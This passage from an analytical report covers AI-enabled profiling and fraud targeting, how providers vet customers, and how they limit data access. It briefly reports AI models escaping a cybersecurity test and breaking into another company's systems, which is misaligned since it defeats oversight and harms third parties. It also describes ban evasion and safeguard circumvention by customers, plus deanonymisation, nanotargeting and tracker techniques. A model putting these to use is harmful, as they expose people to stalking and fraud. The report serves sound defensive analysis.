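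An apparent tie needs the same caution. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment with 101 people, emails written by human experts and fully automated emails both had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. But each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference between the expert and automated emails could have been as much as 28 points in either direction. The trial was large enough only to show that both kinds got more clicks than ordinary scams. In the German experiment, the human writer did much better than the software, though that software used openly available models and the researchers made little effort to optimise it.

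People in the control group can also spoil a trial by secretly using AI. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the study's laptops and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI tools occasionally.

The guidelines advise giving both groups the same interface, so that any difference between them comes from the AI alone. An assessor of misuse should usually ignore this advice, because an attacker gets the whole product, and a convenient interface may provide most of the help to someone who can't write code.

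*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after trying out a test procedure with volunteers, that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do and not pursue statistical power at all. Watching ten people closely may well be the cheapest way to learn which step a tool makes easier, but it can't show that the tool adds nothing, which is what a provider would most like to claim.

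### Measured abilities to locate, identify and profile people

The published tests closest to target selection concern language models that find out things about people. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes several, including one with 200 tasks built from invented social media posts about protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Models had to link accounts belonging to the same person and sort people into categories of interest. Claude Mythos Preview did best at both. A typical task contained about 37,000 words. An analyst would need 2.5 hours just to read that much, while the model finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. The invented posts were repetitive and unnatural, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting performance on real people.

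Anthropic also asked models to work out where people had taken 6,000 public photographs, without search tools or location data. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, and it placed 24% of the photos within 1 km. In an earlier study, the best players of GeoGuessr, an online location-guessing game, had a median error of 151 km, though they worked from street-level images and could look around the scene.

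A third test used a week of posts from each of 1,697 real Twitter users, taken from an anonymised 2010 dataset. Mythos Preview's median error in locating their homes was 20 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came close at 26 km, so this ability is already beyond any one provider's control.

An error of 20 km identifies a city but not a house. At least one of the six models placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home, which is more relevant to stalking. Anthropic attributed 23 of these to lucky guesses. Another 95 people had mentioned something specific, such as a street or a student residence, and the other 17 had revealed where they lived only through clues such as dialect, transit lines and local events.

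In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify the person behind an anonymous account. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the directly identifying details, and asked an AI agent to work out who each person was. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly (67% recall at 90% precision) and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

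The researchers point out that people who link their real names to an account are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Every person in this test also had a profile to find. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 anonymous accounts belonged to people the agent could identify, and that it named a wrong person for 7% of all accounts, as it did in the test. It would name about 67 real authors and about 70 innocent people, so its precision would fall from 90% to just under half.

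Chen and colleagues measured how much an agent could learn about 30 consenting computer scientists from their names and employers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent took about 21 minutes per person and collected 96 facts, of which about 89 (93%) were correct. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all correct. Academics publish unusually full records of their careers, so the agent would probably find less about most people.

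*Social-HUMINT* (2026) tested the narrower step of extracting personal information from real users' social media. A language model found 711 of 736 items with 15 false alarms, while a rule-based program found 171 with 315 false alarms.

These results affect scoring services because a customer can use a language model to extract facts about people and upload them as columns in a table, including traits that the provider never supplied and would not have agreed to sell. The scoring service could also make profiling affordable by ranking people to shorten the list, since profiling a million people at $3 each would cost $3 million. Testing either tool alone would not reveal these combined uses.

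None of these studies measured uplift, meaning how much more a real attacker would achieve with the tool. Anthropic states that its tests don't measure it directly. Chen and colleagues' comparison with human experts comes closer, but it covers only building a profile, not using it.

### Testing without harming anyone

An assessor should test on invented people or on people who have agreed to take part. Invented people are safer and work well for checking whether a chain of tools runs and what records it leaves, but they are a poor basis for measuring how well the tools rank people. If the assessor invents a population in which people over 70 answer more letters, any competent model will learn that rule, and the resulting lift will reflect the assessor's assumptions. Measuring lift requires real records of a harmless outcome, such as replies to a charity, used with permission and without names.

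The identification test on Hacker News users took another approach. Those users had already made their identities public, so the researchers could check the answers without unmasking anyone. They also withheld their agent and its instructions. But they also ran the agent on interview transcripts from 33 scientists, whose identities Anthropic had partly obscured before publication, and judged that it had correctly named nine. This test was more realistic, but it identified people who had reason to expect privacy, which a provider testing its own product could hardly justify.

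Experiments that contact people need more care. In the German study, the university's data protection and security offices took part, and a researcher checked every email and removed four. Staff received a briefing beforehand and an explanation afterwards. Heiding and colleagues told participants to expect "targeted marketing emails" and revealed the phishing only at the end, because a warning would have made people suspicious. An assessor can avoid this deception by asking people to judge messages in a survey. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) did this with two groups of 35. One group rated AI-written phishing emails and the other rated real phishing emails, in both cases mixed with harmless ones. However, people who are looking for fraud may behave differently from people reading their ordinary mail.

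A whole-task test should send its messages to dummy mailboxes, because an automated chain of steps may act outside the test. Musheno describes how OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems. He adds that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce real conditions, so assessors should publish their limitations along with the scores.

Even a perfectly realistic test would measure ability, not a user's intent. The thesis *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions* used a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm to study personalisation. Marketers and fraudsters both use this technique, and an increase in clicks would interest both groups.

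## Deciding who may use the tool

A fraudster and a charity can upload the same records and download the same scores, so a provider has to look outside the tool for signs of intent. Customer vetting means checking who customers are and what they intend, before and during access. Staff at Epsilon, KBM and Macromark had often seen the evidence that vetting is meant to find, but sold to fraudsters anyway. A vetting procedure therefore has to specify who can refuse a customer as well as what to check.

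### Five checks and what they cost

The times below are assumptions for the fictional lead-scoring service, with staff time at $40 an hour.

| Check | Minutes | Cost | What it can catch | How a fraudster can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | 15 | $10 | Shell companies, and people refused before under another name | Recruit a front person with a clean record |
| Stated purpose | 6 | $4 | Requests for data that the purpose doesn't need | Lie |
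| Complaints and court records | 15 | $10 | Known frauds | Start a new company |
| Sample of the message | 12 | $8 | Letters that are plainly false | Submit one letter and send another |
| Renewal, once a year | 15 | $10 | New complaints, new owners, changed uses | Finish within the year |

The first four checks take 48 minutes and cost $32 per customer. Running them on all 20,000 customers would cost $640,000 and take 16,000 hours, about a year's work for eight people. Renewals would add $200,000 a year.

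A provider should record the customers it refuses by owner, address and bank account, because a company can change its name. In August 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, a Macromark executive advised a client on restructuring its company so that it could change names often and escape the attention of law enforcement. A provider that recorded refusals by company name would treat each new name as a new customer.

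Epsilon's staff looked into the identity of a prize mailer they signed as a client in 2017. The company admitted in the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) that an employee noticed the client used Gmail addresses and a private mailbox. The client had also registered its corporate name within the previous sixty days, yet it claimed more than 178,000 customers.

Many honest new businesses use Gmail and a private mailbox. If 5% of the example service's honest customers and 60% of its malicious ones did so, a rule against this would exclude 999 honest customers and 12 malicious ones, a precision of 1.2%. The customer count is much stronger evidence, because a two-month-old company could hardly have won 178,000 customers under its own name. A service has reason to question a customer who uses a mailbox, and to refuse one who can't explain a contradiction.

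For the second check, the customer writes down what it sells, whom it will contact and what its label measures. The customer can easily lie. Anthropic, for example, describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who sought German magnetometers, supposedly for civilian biomedical work, in an operation that probably supplied Russian government and defence customers. The statement is still worth four dollars because it lets the checker ask why a theatre needs a column on recent bereavements, and it gives the provider grounds to close the account if the customer later does something else.

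Complaints and court records are easy to search. When KBM looked into a prospective client that ran a sweepstakes mailing, an employee reported that "they're coming up as scams in google (not surprising)". A search finds nothing on a company that started last month, so a clean result is weaker evidence about a new business than about an old one.

Reading the sample message is the most informative check against mail fraud. An untrained clerk could have seen that the letter from Epsilon's 2017 client was false, because it promised the same prize to thousands of people. In February 2012, the owner of a mailing list wrote to a Macromark executive about a man whose wife had Alzheimer's disease and believed she had won. The owner wrote "I must say no" to offers like that, but Macromark kept supplying clients who made them.

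A customer can submit a harmless letter and mail a different one, so someone has to check what was sent. If the provider supplies the names, it can add a few staff addresses to the list and compare the letters that arrive with the one submitted. A security service searching for protesters may send no message, so this check does not guard against that misuse.

A large new order or a change of owner should also trigger a renewal check. This rule would have required someone at Epsilon to ask why the prize mailer's second order was nearly five times as large as its first.

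### Who may overrule a refusal

KBM's checks worked until the last step. Its finance department found several warning signs when it reviewed the sweepstakes client, and the department's controller held up the sale by declining to give the client credit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the general manager of the sales unit and a vice president then persuaded the controller to approve the client, and KBM began shipping data shortly afterwards.

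KBM licensed more than 100,000 names to this client. At the $60 to $70 per 1,000 names that smaller clients would have paid, 100,000 names would have cost about $6,500. KBM's later settlement cost it $33.5 million in compensation for victims and an $8.5 million penalty, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. KBM Group, LLC*.

The controller had power only over credit, which a client that paid in advance would not have needed. Epsilon's staff also treated fraud as a credit risk. The employee who listed the prize mailer's warning signs wrote, "We have to be careful, but I think they will mail aggressively," and told a colleague to limit how much the client could owe, so that Epsilon wouldn't lose much if the authorities shut the client down. Vetting has to assess whether the customer will harm other people, which a credit check doesn't cover.

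At both companies, the staff who dealt with fraudsters were paid based on sales. The penalties came years later and fell mainly on the companies. Simmons and Sherman estimate Epsilon's revenue at $2.1 billion a year, so a unit that brought in 1% of it earned about $21 million a year. The $150 million settlement equalled roughly seven years of the unit's revenue, but Epsilon agreed to it in 2021, four years after the last sales. An employee deciding on a client in 2012 stood to earn a commission and probably gave little thought to a future settlement.

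KBM had no formal policy against supplying deceptive clients. Some employees refused clients that had been in trouble with the law, but only temporarily and on their own initiative. Managers resisted stricter standards. A few months after a court stopped one "psychic" mailer, KBM signed up another, which its broker had openly described as similar.

These failures suggest a few rules for the example service. The person who approves customers should not earn commission or report to anyone who does. Sales staff may supply evidence in a customer's favour but may not decide. One named executive outside sales may overrule a refusal, with written reasons, and the board should receive a list of every such case. Some refusals should be final, such as when a court has barred the customer from mailing or the sample letter is plainly false.

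A company with six employees may have nobody independent of sales. It could make more refusals automatic and pay an outside lawyer to decide disputed cases, which should be few. No internal rule would have helped at Macromark, because its executives assisted the fraudsters, and only someone outside such a company can stop it.

### What the settlements required

Epsilon's settlement required two of the checks above. The company had to research clients in public sources, including the websites of enforcement agencies, and review samples of what they planned to send. Where feasible, it also had to verify that clients sent the letters it had reviewed. A senior executive with "an adequate level of autonomy from management" had to oversee the programme and be able to report directly to the chief executive or another appropriate executive.

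Simmons and Sherman object that the agreements with Epsilon and KBM left the compliance programmes largely to the companies, without pointing them to the know-your-customer practices of other industries. The agreements' wording mostly supports this objection. Epsilon had to perform its checks only where "reasonable, practicable, and appropriate", and its agreement doesn't specify how many letters to read, which findings require a refusal or who may overrule one. A company could meet such terms and still repeat what happened at KBM.

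The government could still charge Epsilon damages for any measure it judged the company had failed to carry out effectively, and Epsilon had to report to it at least once a year for thirty months. But prosecutors decided an independent monitor was unnecessary, partly because Epsilon had already closed the unit and hired an outside compliance expert. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the new checks ever stopped a fraudster.

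### Legal duties to check buyers

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law, comes closest to a full vetting procedure. It covers consumer reports, broadly the files that lenders, insurers and employers use to judge people. Under the U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures*, buyers must identify themselves, certify their purpose and certify that they will use the report for nothing else. Before supplying a report to a new buyer, the seller must make a reasonable effort to verify the buyer's identity and purpose. It may not sell the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the buyer has another purpose.

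The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* limits the use of these reports to a closed list of purposes, such as lending, insurance, employment and transactions that the consumer started. It allows unsolicited marketing without the consumer's authorisation only for firm offers of credit or insurance, and people can opt out of the marketing lists.

The Act's list of permitted purposes includes neither prize letters nor theatre subscription offers, so applying the whole Act to lead scoring would end most honest uses along with the fraud. Ordinary marketing data generally falls outside the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices* (2025) withdrew a proposed rule that would have brought more data brokers under it. A scoring company can still copy the Act's procedure without its list of purposes. Under a rule like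 the Act's, KBM's managers would have had to address the evidence of fraud before selling.

A seller may also owe a duty to the people in its data. In October 1999, Liam Youens shot and killed Amy Lynn Boyer outside her workplace in New Hampshire. According to *Internet Private Investors Could Be Liable for Acts of a Stalker*, he had bought her social security number and her home and work addresses from Docusearch, an online information broker, which had used a pretext phone call to find out where she worked.

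People usually have no duty to protect others from a third party's crimes. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), the New Hampshire Supreme Court made an exception for information brokers, who must take reasonable care when they disclose someone's personal information to a client. The court reasoned that stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results of selling such information. It was answering legal questions from a federal court, and its ruling is binding only on New Hampshire law. The case also concerned one named woman's address, so a victim of mail fraud would have to persuade a court that a ranked list of thousands of people creates a similar risk. That seems easier to argue if the list contains older people who have answered prize letters.

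The Justice Department's Data Security Program restricts bulk sales of Americans' sensitive personal data to "countries of concern", which include China, Russia and Iran, and to people and companies linked to them. *New DOJ Restrictions on Cross Border Data Transactions Take Effect April 8* explains that the rule can cover a company even if other laws don't class it as a data broker. Sales to any other foreign buyer require a contract that bars the buyer from passing the data on to those countries. Corporate Compliance Insights' *What DOJ Expects From Bulk Data Transfer Compliance Program* adds that the Department suggests requiring foreign buyers to certify periodically that they have complied.

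Under current fraud vetting, a fraudster whom one broker refuses can try the next, and nobody has to warn the second broker. The same rule in the Code of Federal Regulations addresses this problem for prohibited data sales by requiring a US company that rejects an offer to take part in one to report the offer to the Justice Department within 14 days. A similar duty for suspected fraud would let the authorities notice a customer who tries several suppliers in a month.

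California's Delete Act of 2023 protects people without requiring anyone to vet buyers. It lets residents use a single state-run system to ask every registered data broker to delete their records, and from August 2026 brokers must collect new requests at least every 45 days. Deletion works even when vetting fails, because it removes the person from every registered broker's lists. But people who believe they have won a prize are unlikely to file a request, and a service that only scores its customers' own lists does not sell the data the law covers.

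Criminal liability depends on what the seller knew. A company can be guilty of conspiracy to commit fraud through the acts of its employees, even if they work in one small unit, as at Epsilon. The employees are liable too. Reger and Lytle of Epsilon and Newman of Macromark were all convicted.

A provider is safer reading its customers' letters and letting someone act on what they contain, since US courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. But a provider that reads the letters and sells anyway creates the evidence against itself, as Macromark did with its files of samples.

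### Open, tiered and approved-user access

A provider can let anyone use the tool, check only customers who want the riskier features, or approve every customer in advance. The table compares these options for the example service. We assume that 2,000 customers, including all 20 malicious ones, want the age and income data that the service buys from a broker. We also assume that the four initial checks catch half of the malicious customers and wrongly refuse 1% of the honest ones.

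| Access | Customers checked | Cost of checks | Malicious customers refused | Honest customers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiered | 2,000 | $64,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Approved users only | 20,000 | $640,000 | 10 | 200 |

Tiered access refuses as many malicious customers here as full approval does, but requires reviewing only a tenth as many people. About a third of its refusals are correct, compared with about 5% under full approval, because malicious customers make up 1% of the people who want the added data and only 0.1% of all customers. The advantage shrinks if some malicious customers are content with the basic service. If only 8 of the 20 wanted the added data, tiered access would refuse 4 and miss the other 16.

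Arguments for limiting access to approved users come mostly from areas where mistakes could be catastrophic. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) notes that the same request to an AI system can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. A system that can't tell the difference will refuse some honest users and help some dangerous ones, so the paper proposes giving sensitive answers only to verified users.

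Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology in September 2026, after finding scientists who had used Claude to study toxins. One had built an atlas of venom molecules to develop painkillers, but it also included molecules that could paralyse. The company had designed its automated filter to keep known biological weapons from novices, so the filter let most of this work through, as intended. Anthropic argues that no filter can allow the benefits and prevent the harm when it can't detect the user's intent, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

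The premise fits lead scoring even better, since a table of numbers reveals less about intent than a question about toxins. But the conclusion fits less well, because a provider can usually check a biologist's employer, laboratory and publications, while a small mail-order company may have only a website. The possible harm is also smaller, so preventing mail fraud justifies turning away far fewer honest users than preventing a pandemic does. Approval doesn't reveal intent either. Anthropic doesn't claim that the toxin researchers meant any harm, and some of them worked on state-supported projects that could have passed an institutional check.

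Anthropic already runs such a programme for computer security, where the skills for defending a system also help in attacking one. Everyone can use its general models for everyday work such as reviewing their own code. Professionals who need more can apply through the *Cyber Verification Program*, which since October 2026 has had three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants describe their organisation and their work, and confirm that they have the security controls their tier requires. For the Specialized tier, Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation in depth.

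A scoring company could copy several of the programme's terms. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access after granting it. By default, it also requires approved users to let it retain their data so that it can monitor them. A company that wants to use its access to serve clients needs separate approval for each service. In the services Anthropic currently considers, those clients receive finished work, such as a report, and never use the model themselves.

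Checks on identity alone are becoming more common, even where access is otherwise open. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that from July 2026 Anthropic could ask users of its consumer plans for government identification and biometric data, but that business subscriptions are exempt. A lead-scoring service could not exempt businesses, because all its customers are businesses and the fraudsters who bought from Epsilon were businesses too.

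### Resellers, small customers and free software

Vetting the account holder achieves little if somebody else uses the account. Anthropic found one account that was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Suspected members of ShinyHunters used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Another operator, who ran a platform for life scientists in countries where Claude is not available, regained access within days of a ban and was using subscriptions registered to new identities within weeks. The platform sent other companies' models prompts that Claude would have refused.

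These people evaded bans and regional blocks, which are easier to get around than an approval process. The security programme's rules also make stolen access keys less useful. Members of its Defense tier must stop using keys by 15 December 2026, and until then each key expires after seven days. Under that limit, the thieves could have used each key for at most a week.

Lead scoring is resold in a more ordinary way when marketing agencies run campaigns for many clients from one account. If an agency has 15 clients, checking only the agency leaves 15 businesses unexamined. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, anyone who buys a consumer report to resell it must tell the original seller who will use it and for what purpose, and must make reasonable efforts to verify both. The example service could ask agencies for the same information, although a dishonest agency could invent it.

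Vetting burdens small customers more than large ones. A $32 check is trivial for a customer who pays $10,000 a year, but it is more than a month's fee for one who pays $25 a month. New and informal businesses also show more of the usual warning signs. AI companies' access programmes also put small customers at a disadvantage. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier of Anthropic's security programme, and they need a paid plan. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

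A provider can reduce this burden without dropping the checks by accepting an official charity registration as proof of identity, paying the fee itself, and telling refused customers what evidence would change the decision. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, which would be tolerable for a theatre planning next season but not for a charity responding to an earthquake. If the basic service were open to everyone, the charity could start working on its own donor list immediately.

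Refused customers can also turn to free modelling software, which needs no account. This weakens vetting most when the account offers only the provider's model. On the earlier profit figures, refusing a skilled fraudster such an account prevents $0.2 million of profit, while refusing an account that includes the added data prevents $2.22 million. A provider with limited staff should therefore spend most of its checking time on customers who ask for data.

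## Limiting what users can do with data and scores

Some malicious customers will pass any vetting, so a provider also has to limit what an approved account can do. It can remove data fields, refuse small audiences, limit the number or precision of its answers, restrict data to a specific purpose, send messages itself instead of handing over the list, or plant false names in the data. Each of these limits blocks some kinds of misuse but barely affects others, and the limits also burden honest customers.

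### Removing sensitive fields

A provider can delete fields such as age, religion or health so that nobody can select people by them. This often fails because other fields reveal the same information. Suppose 20% of the people on a list are over 65 and the service deletes everyone's age. The list still shows who has an old-fashioned first name, who has a landline and who pays by cheque, and each of these clues is three times as common among the over-65s as among others. If the clues occur independently within each age group, a person with all three has an 87% chance of being over 65. A model fitted to a label that is common among older people will use such combinations even if nobody intended it to.

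Facebook removed data fields on a large scale after a housing discrimination lawsuit. In 2019 it built a version of its lookalike tool for housing, credit and job ads that ignored age, gender, postcode, school, religious and political views, and a few other fields. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* tested the ordinary and restricted tools with the same starting lists, drawn from voter records, and ran the same ad to the resulting audiences.

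| Starting list | Measure | Ordinary tool | Restricted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | Share of ad delivery to women | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All 65 or over | Share of ad delivery to people 65 or over | 66.4% | 48.5% |
| All 65 or over | Share of ad delivery to people 55 or over | 86.0% | 71.7% |

The restriction reduced the skew towards older people, but nearly half of the delivery still went to people aged 65 or over. The racial skew was slightly stronger with the restricted tool. When the researchers started from a list of Black voters, the ordinary tool's audience included 61.0% of a large sample of other Black voters and 16.0% of a similar sample of white voters. The restricted tool's audience included 62.3% and 12.3%, respectively. These racial figures cover only people whose race appeared in North Carolina's voter records, a small part of each audience.

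Deleting options from a menu has the same weakness. Facebook dropped an option called "African American (US)" in 2020. Zang (2021), in *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, found that a new option, "African-American Culture", contained 75% fewer white users, so the replacement was probably a more precise way to select people by race. The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove Sensitive Ads. Here's What It Left Behind* (2022) reported that some sensitive options were still available, and a Meta spokesperson called their removal "an ongoing process".

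Removing an option doesn't always hurt honest advertisers. In 2025 Meta stopped letting advertisers exclude people by interest. *Removal of Detailed Targeting Exclusions* (Alston and Hakobyan, 2025) reported a test in which the median cost of a sale or other desired action was 22.6% lower without these exclusions. But the test didn't measure harm, and an exclusion can protect people. A responsible bookmaker, for example, might want to keep its ads away from people interested in addiction recovery.

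Withholding all the data a scoring service adds protects against misuse much better than deleting only the fields that sound sensitive. In the earlier estimate, withholding everything cut the fraudster's profit by two thirds. Deleting only the age band would reduce it less, because income and other fields would still help the fraudster find the same people. Withholding the data also makes the service less useful to honest customers. If the added data were equally useful to a charity, withholding it would reduce the share of people who reply found in the top tenth of the charity's ranking from 50% to 30%.

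The provider also has to deal with fields that customers upload. Meta's developer page *Custom Audience* explains that Meta blocks uploaded audiences that appear to use health or financial information. Since January 2026, customers also can't build lookalike audiences from flagged lists, according to Meta's *Version 24.0* (2025). Such checks work best when the name of a list or its columns reveals the subject.

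### Minimum audience sizes

A minimum audience size is meant to stop a customer from singling out one person. *Unique on Facebook* (González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known test of this limit, an attempt to show Facebook ads to one chosen person and nobody else.

Facebook assigns its users interests, such as "Italian food", and an advertiser can require several interests at once. The researchers had the interest lists of 2,390 volunteers, with a median of 426 interests each. They looked up how many people shared thousands of combinations of these interests, among 1.5 billion users in 50 countries. Facebook did not report audiences below 20 people, so the researchers fitted a curve to the larger ones and extended it:

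$$\log(\text{audience size}) = B - A\log(N+1)$$

*N* is the number of interests, and *A* and *B* are constants fitted to the data. The curve reaches an audience of one person when *N* is 10<sup>*B*/*A*</sup> − 1. The researchers estimated that a user's 4 rarest interests, or 22 picked at random, would identify that user with 90% probability.

In October and November 2020, researchers ran 21 Facebook ad campaigns aimed at three members of their own team. They counted a campaign as a success only if the target had clicked on the ad and saved a copy of it, and Facebook reported that the ad had reached only one person.

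| Random interests used | Campaigns that reached only the target | People reached by each of the other campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 9,824 to 89,328 |
| 7 | 0 of 3 | 1,843 to 2,992 |
| 9 | 0 of 3 | 743 to 1,152 |
| 12 | 1 of 3 | 152 and 201 |
| 18 | 2 of 3 | 92 |
| 20 | 3 of 3 | None |
| 22 | 3 of 3 | None |

The nine successful campaigns cost €0.12 in total, and Facebook charged nothing for three of them. The sample was small, with only three targets, and these were the researchers themselves, who knew their own interests. An outsider would have had to infer about 18 of a target's interests.

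On LinkedIn, an outsider could get the information needed to target someone with ads from that person's profile. Merino, González-Cabañas and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Implementation of Nanotargeting on LinkedIn Based on Publicly Available Non-PII*, targeted three team members using their locations and between 7 and 19 of their listed skills. Twelve of the 15 ad campaigns reached only the intended person, each for less than $0.70.

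Both platforms appeared to have limits that should have prevented this. Facebook hid the size of any audience below 1,000 but still ran the campaign. It also required at least 100 people on an uploaded list, but it counted them before the advertiser's other criteria narrowed the audience. LinkedIn's guidelines set a minimum of 300, which its review of new campaigns did not enforce.

González-Cabañas and colleagues recommended that Facebook require at least 1,000 active users in a campaign's final audience. They also suggested limiting each campaign to fewer than nine interests. An advertising company told them that under 1% of campaigns were likely to use more than nine, so this limit would inconvenience very few honest advertisers.

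The team reported the problem to LinkedIn in April 2023. LinkedIn's reviewers rejected the report as out of scope, but by November the company was enforcing its minimum. Meta merged some of its interests into broader groups between October 2025 and January 2026, which should make combinations of interests less revealing. Its software can also show ads to people outside the audience an advertiser chose, as Meta's *Advantage Targeting* describes. This makes it harder to reach one person alone, but it also lets a system that may find fraud victims by itself choose more of the audience.

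Meta may still enforce its limits unevenly. In *Have you ever seen this error?*, Jon Loomer, who writes about Facebook advertising, describes building a lookalike audience from a list of at most nine people, although Meta's error message gives a minimum of 100.

In 2025, Google reduced its minimum audience size to 100 active users across its search, display and YouTube advertising, according to Search Engine Land's *Google lowers audience size limits across Ads*. It also cut the minimum for its Audience Insights reports from 1,000 to 100. Small advertisers benefit most, since a theatre with 300 subscribers can't use a service that requires 1,000.

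A minimum audience size does nothing to stop someone running a prize scam who wants to reach 100,000 people. It makes targeting one person only slightly more expensive. In the Facebook experiment, one campaign reached its target among 152 people for €19.28, which a determined stalker could afford. Showing the message to 151 other people also doesn't protect the target if only the target would understand it.

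A minimum list size is nearly useless when a service returns a separate score for every contact. If the minimum is 100, a customer who wants one person's score can upload that person with 99 others and ignore the other scores.

### Why harmless queries add up

Statisticians faced a similar problem decades ago in databases that answer questions about groups but are supposed to keep individual records secret. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing questions about very small groups, which designers thought would protect people, almost never works.

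Their example is an invented college department with twelve people, whose database only gives totals for groups of two to ten. The five women earn a total of $90,000, and the four who are not computer science professors earn a total of $75,000. A user can get both totals and subtract one from the other to learn that the only female computer science professor earns $15,000.

A "tracker" is a group that a questioner uses to pad a forbidden question, one that covers too few records, until it covers enough to be answered. The questioner then removes the padding by subtraction. Denning and colleagues showed that one suitable medium-sized group can recover the answer to any forbidden question, and that such groups nearly always exist and are easy to find. A minimum group size high enough to rule them out would leave the database almost useless for statistics.

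The example service would have this problem if it reported the average income of an uploaded list but hid each person's income. If 500 people average $42,000 and adding one more raises the average to $42,100, the new person's income is 501 × $42,100 − 500 × $42,000, or $92,100. Rounding averages to the nearest $100 could throw this figure off by up to about $50,000 either way. But a patient customer could repeat the comparison with other groups and combine the results to narrow the estimate.

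A provider can refuse a question that overlaps too much with an earlier one, or limit the number of questions. Either rule also affects an honest analyst, who may rerun the same report ten times while correcting a list. Both rules fail if a customer opens several accounts, so the provider has to apply them to the verified owner, not to each account.

Limiting how many names a customer can download would instead slow down large frauds. If new customers could download only 5,000 names a month, the fraudster in the earlier example would need 20 months to collect the top tenth of the ranking. The fraudster would still earn about $150,000 a month on average, and more at first, because the best prospects come first. The limit therefore mainly gives victims time to complain and the provider time to act. A charity with 60,000 donors would have to wait a year for its full list unless the provider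 raised the limit for established customers.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a set of answers can reveal about one person. Software adds random noise to each answer, and a number called ε (epsilon) sets how much. Take any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's record. A noisy procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*:

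$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. The usual method for a count adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 here. Noise of that size hardly matters for a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 5 meaningless.

Each answer uses up part of a privacy budget, and the amounts add up, so fifty queries at ε = 0.1 use a total of ε = 5. The table below shows what this means for an investigator who starts out 50% sure that someone's record is in a database of people with gambling debts.

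| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Total ε | Largest change in probability | Greatest certainty the investigator could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |

These are worst-case bounds, and more refined accounting gives a somewhat lower total if the provider accepts a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. To keep the total at 0.1 over 50 queries, the provider would have to answer each one at ε = 0.002. The noise in a count would then average 500, which would ruin most reports for a small business. Customers can also pool their answers, so fifty customers who make one query each can together learn as much as one who makes fifty.

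Differential privacy hides whether a particular person's record was used, but not general facts about people. For example, a model trained with strong differential privacy on 50,000 old mailings could correctly learn that recently widowed people over 75 are five times as likely as others to answer a prize letter. An 80-year-old widow who was never in that data will still get a high score when a customer uploads her age and marital status, so a fraudster can use the model to find her. This does not break the privacy guarantee, because the model would be almost the same with or without any one person's record.

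A provider could instead add noise to the ranking itself, so that each person's place hardly depended on their own record. This would stop target selection, but also lead scoring. If the selection is ε-differentially private, no person can be more than *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as likely to be selected as they would be with a different record, so the lift can't exceed *e*<sup>ε</sup>, which is 1.11 at ε = 0.1. Giving the charity a lift of 5 would require an ε of at least 1.6, and the fraudster would get the same lift.

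The guarantee also weakens for groups. If a fraudster adds 1,000 victims' records to a shared database, the bound for the whole group at ε = 0.1 is *e*<sup>100</sup>, which is too large to restrict anything. Differential privacy would not have stopped fraudsters' records from improving the models at Epsilon and KBM. It is useful when a service pools customers' records and wants to stop one customer from learning what a particular person bought elsewhere.

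### Rules about purpose and past use

Purpose-based access control attaches a list of permitted purposes to each data field. Customers declare a purpose with each request, and the software releases only the fields whose lists include that purpose. The example service could release its age band for advertising retirement homes but not for prize promotions.

Requiring customers to declare a purpose doesn't stop a fraudster from claiming to sell retirement homes, so this control also depends on checking the customer's identity and message. It works better against customers who change what they do after approval. For example, a theatre that has declared ticket sales would have to make a new declaration to obtain income data for a loan offer, and that would leave a record. Honest customers have to do some paperwork and are occasionally refused wrongly because their purpose isn't on the list.

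Other rules depend on what a user has already seen. David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed the best-known one in 1989 for consultants who advise competing companies. Under the Brewer–Nash model, a consultant may open any bank's files first, but can't then open the files of any rival bank. A marketing agency could apply the same rule by blocking staff who have worked with one charity's donor list from opening another's.

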